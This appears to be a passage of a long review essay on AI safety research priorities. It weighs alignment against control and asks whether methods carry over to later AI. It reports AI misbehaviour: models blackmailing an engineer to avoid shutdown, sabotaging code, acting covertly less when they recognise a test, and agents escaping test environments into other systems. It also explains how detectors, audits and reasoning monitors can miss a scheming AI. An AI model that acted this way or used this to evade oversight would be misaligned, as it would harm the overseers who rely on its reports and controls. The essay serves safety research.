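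Researchers can reduce this conflict by starting with tests. A test shows which AI is good enough at conceptual work, and it adds little to the AI's ability if developers don't train on it. Training data and methods carry more risk, especially if researchers publish them, because every developer can then use them to build more capable AI. The case for developing them is much stronger when a particular company has committed to using the improvement for an earlier and more careful handoff.

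## Whether work on early systems helps with later ones

If most safety research is useful at both stages, researchers can disagree about which stage matters more and still choose the same projects. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, made a closely related objection to Xu's proposal for an even split between alignment and control. Shah said the proposal assumes that people can sort research topics into those two groups, which he thinks they can't do for most topics.

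### Topics and reasons

Shah placed a few topics clearly on one side. He counted limiting what an AI can reach, for instance by not connecting it to the internet, as control, and theoretical work on some ways of supervising AI as alignment. But his longest list was of topics that could be either, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), tests of what a model can do, searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and AI that criticises the work of other AI. Xu had already said that a good deal of research helps with both. He wanted more people to ask how such research could be useful even if it fails to produce an aligned AI.

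Greenblatt agreed with Shah and had told Xu so after reading a draft. He thinks the useful distinction is between two reasons for believing an AI is safe. One is that the AI couldn't do serious harm without getting caught, and the other is that it wouldn't try. The same method can support either reason, but people have to test it differently in each case.

Suppose a detector that uses a model's internals flags 30% of the harmful actions a scheming AI takes. If the AI needs 20 such actions to cause a catastrophe, and the detector's misses are independent, the chance that all 20 go unflagged is 0.7²⁰, or about one in 1,250. If the AI needs only one action, the chance that it goes unflagged is 70%. Greenblatt therefore wants evaluators to measure how reliable a detector is and ask how many actions an AI would need.

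A developer might instead use a detector before deployment, to find out whether the AI would scheme. Suppose the developer puts the chance of scheming at 20%, and the detector catches 30% of schemers and never flags an honest AI. A clean result lowers that estimate only to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.8), or about 15%. Running the detector again doesn't help if it misses the same AI every time. So a detector that is very useful for control may barely help a developer decide whether to trust an AI.

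This matters for the two stages because either reason will do for early AI, whereas a handoff depends almost entirely on the second.

Overlap between control and alignment work also changes what the proposed percentages mean. In his reply to Shah, Greenblatt guessed that about 20% of all safety research, and perhaps 30% of safety work at AI companies, should specifically address control that doesn't rely on looking inside the model. He left out work on making AI more useful for alignment research. He also wanted people who study oversight to consider how their results would fit into an argument for control, which he often finds more straightforward than the argument for alignment. If 20 projects in 100 help only with control, 30 only with alignment and 50 with both, control's share is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether none, half or all of each shared project is counted as control. The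 field could move much closer to Xu's even split without anyone changing topic if people on shared topics designed some of their experiments with control in mind.

Shah supported more work on control and disagreed mainly with the strength of Xu's recommendation. He said control research had so far differed from most safety work by describing the danger very concretely and assuming the worst about the AI. He was less sure that everyone else should adopt these practices.

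Redwood Research has itself moved towards the shared topics. Shlegeris wrote that he regretted focusing so much on methods that ignore a model's internals. His team had preferred these methods because they allow a cautious safety argument that outsiders can follow, but he had come to doubt that companies would make such arguments.

### Six kinds of research

Sorting research by stage, where Shah sorted it by alignment and control, also leaves a large shared middle.

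| Research | Use with early transformative AI | Use with researcher-replacing AI | Stage that gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Show whether an AI could defeat its safeguards | Help people decide whether to hand over research | Early, because more capable AI is better at recognising tests |
| Interpretability | Could reveal sabotage that a reader of the AI's work would miss | Could tell a trustworthy AI from a schemer that passes every behavioural test | Both |
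| Studies of deliberately misaligned models | Show which safeguards catch bad behaviour | Show which kinds of training remove a hidden aim | Both, if real schemers are similar |
| Oversight of hard tasks | Catches slop and sabotage in research | Lets people train AI on work they couldn't otherwise judge | Both |
| Training for honesty | Makes an AI's reports of its work more reliable | Gives people grounds to believe an AI they can't check | Later, because people can still check much of what early AI reports |
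| Theory | Rarely affects how a company uses its next model | Could justify trust where no test is possible | Later |

Work on deliberately misaligned models is the least certain to help with later systems. Greenblatt and Larsen warn in their roadmap that a model trained to act like a schemer may be so unlike a real schemer that nothing learned from it carries over. They also suggest studying models that don't scheme but share one property with schemers. In one experiment, a model expressed conservative opinions only when it was confident that the user was conservative, adapting to its audience much as a schemer would. Researchers can create many varied examples of this kind and test whether a method works on all of them or only on one.

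Restricting an AI's access may help with later systems too. One commenter on Xu's post argued that if the first powerful misaligned AI stays under control, researchers can test alignment ideas on it instead of guessing what a future AI will be like. The commenter acknowledged that this works only if at least some copies of the AI are bad at hiding their misalignment.

### Wentworth's argument about generalisation

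All these later benefits assume that what researchers learn from one AI will still be true of the next. Wentworth disputes this in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He considers whether control research could be valuable for its lessons about superintelligence, even if early AI never solves alignment. He points out that control researchers mostly don't claim this, and often say they don't expect their methods to work on superintelligence. More broadly, he thinks most current experimental alignment work is unlikely to carry over even across fairly minor changes in AI.

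His example starts with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Today a person can read that reasoning. But developers might reach much stronger AI by making it hundreds or thousands of times longer, until it resembles the written record of a whole society. Wentworth expects several difficulties:

- Nobody could read more than a small part of the record. At 250 words a minute, 10,000 words take 40 minutes, but ten million take about four months of full-time work.
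- Spot checks would help little, because a passage makes sense only in context. If a problem is visible only to someone who has read two particular passages, a random 1% sample has about a one in 10,000 chance of containing both.
- Summarising the record accurately would be a hard research problem in its own right.
- Some part of the society would probably be thinking about deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned, so finding such a passage would prove little.
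- The words might have little to do with the effects. Wentworth compares this to a charity whose staff constantly discuss reducing poverty but whose work often does something quite different.

The example is a serious problem for any plan that relies on reading an AI's reasoning, and many current plans do. It is much less of a problem for other methods. For instance, an AI without access to a company's model weights can't steal them, however long it thinks. Reasoning would also probably grow longer in steps, giving researchers some chance to notice that their methods were failing and adapt them.

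One commenter distinguished three levels of AI: useful but weaker than the cleverest people, as clever as von Neumann, and overwhelmingly superintelligent. The commenter wasn't convinced that control would stop working at the second level. It would become harder, and people might get less out of the AI, but they could choose how many such AIs to run and what to use them for. Shlegeris agreed, and expected existing techniques to reduce the risk drastically, especially if developers tested them on those AIs. He thought control would probably be of some help even with "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admitted the phrase was vague. Wentworth strongly disagreed with one of Shlegeris's suggested checks against false answers, but added that he wasn't claiming the underlying problem was very hard to solve.

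Another participant thought many current alignment methods would probably extend to more general AI built on today's language models, though in a complicated way.

These replies mostly concern AI near the level of the best people, while Wentworth is mainly concerned with superintelligence. For someone planning a handoff, it matters more whether early work helps with AI near that human level, because the AI that takes over would handle the safety of more capable systems. But well before superintelligence, an AI's reasoning could become too long for people to read, so Wentworth's example applies to a handoff too.

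### Training against covert behaviour

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports an experiment on how far the effects of alignment training spread. Apollo Research, which tests AI for scheming, ran the experiment with OpenAI on two of OpenAI's 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers gave the models written rules against deceptive and covert actions and trained them to cite and apply these rules in their reasoning. The training covered only a narrow set of situations, in which a model had an incentive to break a rule secretly.

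They then gave the models 26 tests that differed from the training. Some involved sabotage or deliberately poor performance, and the settings ranged from software engineering to corporate work and strategic games. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Training on one kind of covert behaviour therefore carried over quite well to other kinds. In the few remaining cases, the models sometimes ignored the rules or considered them and broke them anyway. Very rarely, they invented rules or badly misrepresented the real ones.

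The result is hard to interpret because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. After training, the share of samples in which o3's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and for o4-mini it rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. Further experiments on o3 showed that this awareness causes it to act covertly less often. Apollo Research also warns, like Clymer's critic, that training against scheming may only teach a model to hide it better.

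Test awareness that the models expressed in writing can't account for the whole improvement. If every sample in which o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, its true rate of covert actions after training would be about 4.9%, still far below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the same worst case gives 5.8%, against 8.7% before training, so awareness could account for up to about two thirds of the improvement. These estimates are too pessimistic in assuming that awareness always prevents misbehaviour, since the models sometimes misbehaved even after correctly identifying a test, but they also leave out cases where a model may have recognised a test without mentioning it.

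This problem will probably get worse. Apollo Research also compared an early and a late version of a model from an OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model mentioned evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. By the same worst-case reasoning, the true rate could then be 21% when the measured rate is 0.4%, which would make the test almost worthless.

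The researchers also trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which made it much more likely to act covertly in unrelated ways too. Training against scheming then largely suppressed the hidden goal, but a determined search still found cases in which the model pursued it. A real schemer might resist such training, but the researchers had not taught this model to do so, so this was a fairly easy case.

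The experiment also tested what happens when a company later trains a model for other purposes. After more training in skills such as coding, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. The model kept about 94% of its earlier reduction in covert actions, though it began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions.

Apollo Research concludes that this form of the method isn't sufficient for future models. It also found the models' reasoning hard to follow in places, because some of it ran to many pages without a clear conclusion and the models used words in unusual ways. So the first difficulty in Wentworth's example had begun to appear on a small scale by 2025.

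### Evidence across model generations

A company that trains a new model usually changes much more than the amount of training. Anthropic's experience with blackmail is closer to a test of whether alignment methods still work after such changes. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses these dilemmas as a case study for later safety training. According to Anthropic's less technical account of the work, which has the same title, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. The company says that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same evaluation.

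This is good evidence that a company can keep a known problem from recurring across several models. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because Anthropic trained each model anew and could improve its methods in between, so the scores don't show how well an old method would have worked unchanged. The scenario has also been public since 2025, so later models may have learned about it from their training data. Anthropic warns that training directly on situations like those in the test can suppress the behaviour there without much effect elsewhere, though it also reports continued improvement on other behaviours in its automated alignment assessment.

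*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures that have since been found in frontier models acting as agents. The models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. A perfect score on a blackmail test is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well in general. Even if every old fix still works, a new generation of models may need fixes that nobody has thought of yet.

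*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why the same method can produce different results. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then give it alignment training. The researchers added a step in between, in which the model learned from artificial documents about its *model spec*, a description of how it should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. A developer who reuses old alignment training on a new model with a different background therefore can't assume it will have the same effect. The finding is also encouraging, because developers can choose the documents, and the extra step substantially reduced the kind of misbehaviour that Anthropic's fictional dilemmas reveal.

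There is also some evidence on size alone, since Chen and colleagues' fixes for small models also worked on larger ones.

These studies count against Wentworth's claim that current methods rarely survive even minor changes. The methods have kept working in new situations, after extra training and on moderately larger models. But none of the studies tested a change as big as the one in his example, and none involved an AI that could hide its aims for long. A company could test transfer more directly by applying an old training method unchanged to its next model, then measuring the results with unpublished scenarios written after the method was fixed.

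### What transfer would change

When the risk is 10% at the early stage and 20% at the later one, early-stage work is the better choice if more than half of its benefit carries over. If a fraction r of the benefit survives each new generation of AI, rⁿ is left after n generations. With r at 0.9, more than half is left after six generations, but with r at 0.7, slightly less than half is left after two. If the later risk is 99%, about nine tenths of the benefit has to carry over, and even with r at 0.9, too little is left after two generations.

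The 94% that o4-mini kept comes closest to measuring r, but it describes further training of a single model and is probably too high for a new generation. However, researchers can repair a method when it weakens, as Anthropic could between models, and r matters much less if repairs take little work.

If work on early systems helps a lot with later ones, people who disagree about how dangerous the later systems will be would still want much the same research on interpretability, oversight and honesty. They would mainly disagree about work that serves only one stage, such as restricting an AI's access or developing theory.

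Weak transfer would make the choice much harder. Solutions for early AI would soon be out of date, but so would most research on the later stage, because it also uses today's models. Starting on the later stage now would therefore not avoid the problem. This strengthens Greenblatt's case for leaving the work to people who will have the right systems to study. It also strengthens Wentworth's case for theory, which he hopes will apply to many kinds of AI. Weak transfer would most undermine efforts to prepare for a handoff by developing training methods on current models.

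Even if work on early systems transfers weakly to later ones, behavioural tests built on unpublished research problems will probably outlast the training methods. Researchers who expect weak transfer should therefore put more effort into collecting such problems and less into fine-tuning methods for models that companies will soon replace.

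## How AI companies and funders divide the effort

AI companies train the models that most safety research is about, and they employ many of the researchers. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have planned in most detail for AI up to about the level of human experts, and they expect AI to help with whatever comes after.

### What the largest developers plan

Google DeepMind's plan covers AI up to roughly the boundary between the two stages. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) prepare for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think developers could plausibly build powerful AI by 2030, so they prefer methods that a company could quickly add to its existing training process. They doubt that methods with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time.

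The plan by Shah and colleagues combines alignment with control, as Redwood Research also recommends. They leave the new risks of superintelligence to future research because they assume that AI's abilities won't jump unless computing power or research effort does too. A company could then test its methods on each generation of AI and prepare only for the next few increases in scale.

Shah and colleagues don't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time. If AI speeds up its own development, people may have very little time to notice new problems, and AI may have to take on more of the safety work. Their plan doesn't mainly aim to build an AI safety researcher, but they say developers could adapt it for that purpose. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind engineering team for automated alignment research.

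Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* is about AI that has reached expert level in at least some important fields and is starting its first independent alignment projects. It proposes that developers train a model, audit it in several largely independent ways, and retrain it if they find signs of misalignment. They would repeat this until the signs stopped, then keep monitoring the model after deployment. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain why alignment looked so hard.

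According to the essay, about half a dozen good safeguards should be enough for early systems, although this approach mostly gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety. Repeated testing can also select for a model that evades the tests. Suppose the audits miss 5% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 95% of attempts do, the figure is about 49%. A company that has to retrain many times should suspect it is closer to the second case.

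Anthropic expects the approach to start failing once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning. Existing methods may no longer align such AI, and it may get past the audits in ways no human tester could have anticipated. Anthropic would leave much of the research on those systems to the early AI it had already aligned.

In a newer proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the development of its successors. Such limits would matter most between early transformative AI and AI that can replace researchers. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks companies must slow down enough to get through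 the current period safely.

OpenAI had no public alignment agenda in 2025, according to Arb Research, and no named successor to its Superalignment team. Its 2026 documents deal mostly with the models it is training now. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a comprehensive argument about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes AI harder to analyse so rigorously. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

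In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on containment while it trains and tests a model. Alignment becomes more important as the model gets wider access.

For later AI, OpenAI has its target of an automated researcher and, since the end of November, a political proposal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want common safety standards to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The limits could change as confidence in safety methods grew. They do not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

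### How many people work on what

Arb Research estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) in many areas of technical safety. One FTE is the amount of work one full-time person does. Arb Research groups the work by method, so the last column below matches it to the two stages only approximately.

| Research area | Estimated FTEs | Stage it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (improving a model by adjusting what it produces) | More than 500 | Today's products and early AI |
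| Reverse engineering of models' internals | 100–200 | Both |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 | Early |
| Control | 5–50 | Early |
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 | Both |
| AI supervising the improvement of other AI | 1–10 | Both |
| Theory, eight areas added together | 14–73 | Later |

These numbers are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and left out most policy and security work. Some people may appear in more than one row.

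Even so, control is clearly a small field. At the top of its range, it has at most one person for every ten in iterative alignment. That is far below Xu's even split and also below control's share in the 8:1 proposal. But the comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the iterative alignment row includes company teams that also make products more useful. For example, training a chatbot to flatter its users less may help customers more than it helps safety at either stage.

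Work that prepares for handoff is harder to find. The closest row is AI supervising the improvement of other AI, which has at most ten people working on it. Some interpretability research and theory would also help, but few of the people doing it are working on a test of whether an AI is ready to take over research.

Safety teams are also a small part of AI companies. In Arb Research's comparison of five large ones, the estimates range from less than 1% of staff to less than 5%. A company that plans to use AI for safety research would need to give that research a much larger share of its AI labour than it now gives of its human labour. Otherwise, capability research will receive nearly all the benefit.

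Funders also tend to choose projects by method. In 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research directions, including adversarial testing, model transparency and theory, and gave about a hundred example projects. A transparency project could help with early AI, later AI or both, so this list doesn't determine how the grants divide between the stages.

OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a grant programme led by UK AISI that supports independent research. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, this pays for 30 researcher-years. That would add little to iterative alignment, but it could more than double a year's work in one of the smaller areas. Grants of this size therefore make the most difference in neglected subjects, such as theory and tests of readiness for handoff.

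### How the 2026 incidents moved effort

In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was shifting resources towards safety.

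OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that this work had become more urgent because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Many of the jobs that used Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first. So the safeguards delayed capability research more than safety research, at least for a time.

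They also use computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives an estimate that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. With a fixed computing budget, the company could run only about 83% as much of that activity. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Its critics question the same reliance on AI for alignment.

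On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the largest training run it had paused that month, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI was still holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

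Anthropic reassigned staff as well as delaying work. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that by the end of August, the company had resumed the outside cyber evaluations it had paused and moved about 150 product engineers to security. That is three times Arb Research's highest estimate of the number of people working on control in 2025. However, the engineers were not control researchers, and protecting a company's systems only partly overlaps with control work.

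In October, Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market listing documents that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month, mainly to protect its models from theft (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the same stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay may overlap with the one in the filing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

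*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which attributes the delay to a higher standard for alignment and security and says that no incident prompted it. The incidents therefore can't fully explain the movement, even though it followed them. Most of the work is for current models and the next generation, and Anthropic hasn't said how many of the reassigned staff will prepare for AI that can replace researchers.

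As of early December, OpenAI's training pauses had ended, but Anthropic's delay had not. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic had warned investors in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. Its shares nevertheless rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. The rise could have had many causes, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

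### Greenblatt's list of urgent projects

In May 2026, before most of these events became public, Greenblatt listed the projects in technical safety that he most wanted people to push immediately. He called them low-effort notes. They fall into four groups:

- **Better examples of misaligned AI.** Researchers would deliberately train models in a wider range of bad ways. They would also test the dangers of AI that pursues reward or its own continued influence, and perhaps show how misalignment can spread from one AI to another.
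- **Control in practice.** Companies would build and test working safeguards, plan how people should respond to warnings, and learn to detect AI running inside the company without permission.
- **Preparation for handoff.** Researchers would make AI better at conceptual work, study its biases and develop the tests that people will eventually need to judge whether a handoff would go well.
- **Reading unwritten reasoning.** Researchers would prepare for AI that no longer does its important reasoning in words.

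Companies have since put a lot of effort into the second group. The third has received much less visible attention, and Greenblatt wants people to start on early versions of the tests now. He expects some of this work to need a lot of scoring by hand, so waiting for more computing power won't be enough. If each review takes days, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, a test with hundreds of papers would need a large group of experts, who would first have to agree on what counts as good conceptual work.

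Greenblatt also proposes regular public ratings of how much slop and everyday misbehaviour different models produce. He hopes many users would support this because these faults waste their time, and that companies would then compete to reduce them. This could improve alignment research without relying on companies' concern for safety, provided the ratings cover work whose faults are hard to see. Otherwise, companies could score well by making slop look better.

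One reader replied that if Greenblatt is wrong about how people will make AI safe, the work on handoff may mainly become an excuse to advance certain capabilities. Greenblatt partly agreed. He thinks the overall effect on capabilities would be small, and that some of the projects would draw people away from general capability research. But he accepts that other projects would have safety researchers doing work that brings powerful AI closer. He would consider whether capability researchers would do the same work later anyway, and how much the work would help with unrelated abilities.

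These doubts apply least to the tests, because even someone who opposes handoff could use them to show that an AI is not ready.

### Do company plans depend on too many conditions?

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises company plans as *depth-first*, meaning that each step relies on the one before. Its author uses Google DeepMind's plan as the example because it seemed the best of the company plans in April 2025. The author counts eight conditions on which it depends:

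1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
2. People have time to develop safeguards once stronger abilities appear.
3. Someone can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities when an AI has them.
5. People can align the AI that helps with alignment, or spot its misalignment, or use it safely without aligning it.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment.
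7. An AI good enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to humanity's survival.
8. AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, all of them would hold only 43% of the time. At 95% each, they would all hold 66% of the time. The author wants *breadth-first* plans, in which some measures work even when the conditions behind others fail. If a company added a fallback to the 43% plan that worked half the time when the plan failed, its chance of success would rise to 72%, which is more than it would gain by raising every condition to 95%.

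But the conditions are unlikely to be independent. An unexpected jump in AI ability would leave less time for safeguards and make it harder to judge which level of ability is dangerous. This correlation raises the chance that all eight hold above 43%, but it also makes fallbacks less valuable, since the same jump could defeat both alignment and control. The number eight is partly arbitrary, because a critic could divide almost any plan into more conditions. The author recognises that the joint probability matters more than the count.

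The criticism also overstates how much Google DeepMind's plan requires. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's abilities won't jump relative to computing power and research effort, but this still allows for rapid progress in calendar time. They say AI may take on more safety work, but they don't make an automated alignment researcher the plan's main target. Conditions 5 to 8 apply mainly to what comes after the plan, and apply more directly to Anthropic, which expects to rely on early AI once its own methods stop working.

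The author wrote most of the essay in 2025, finished it about a year later, and says the companies' plans may have changed. OpenAI now describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can limit the damage. Anthropic and OpenAI have also shown that they will pause for weeks, which makes the second condition somewhat easier to meet. But a six-week pause may not be long enough to replace a failed alignment method, and METR has found that Anthropic's development is accelerating.

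The layers give a company breadth within one strategy, but no other strategy if the layers together are not enough. The author considers having another strategy the most important kind of breadth. *Putting up Bumpers* at least tells developers to change plans after repeated failures, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that people could not build AI safely. Neither specifies what evidence would be enough to change plans or stop, or what the company would do while its rivals continued.

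The author prefers the approach of Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, whose report on AI governance considers four futures and favours building an "off switch" and then halting dangerous development. The author thinks this approach depends on the fewest conditions. But one condition is that governments act together, which may be less likely than several of Google's conditions all being met. A halt is therefore more convincing as an addition to technical work than as a replacement for it.

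Companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing what they would do if a main step failed, as the author asks. The most useful case to cover is an early AI that is safe enough to use but still produces poor alignment research, because more monitoring or better containment would not improve the research.
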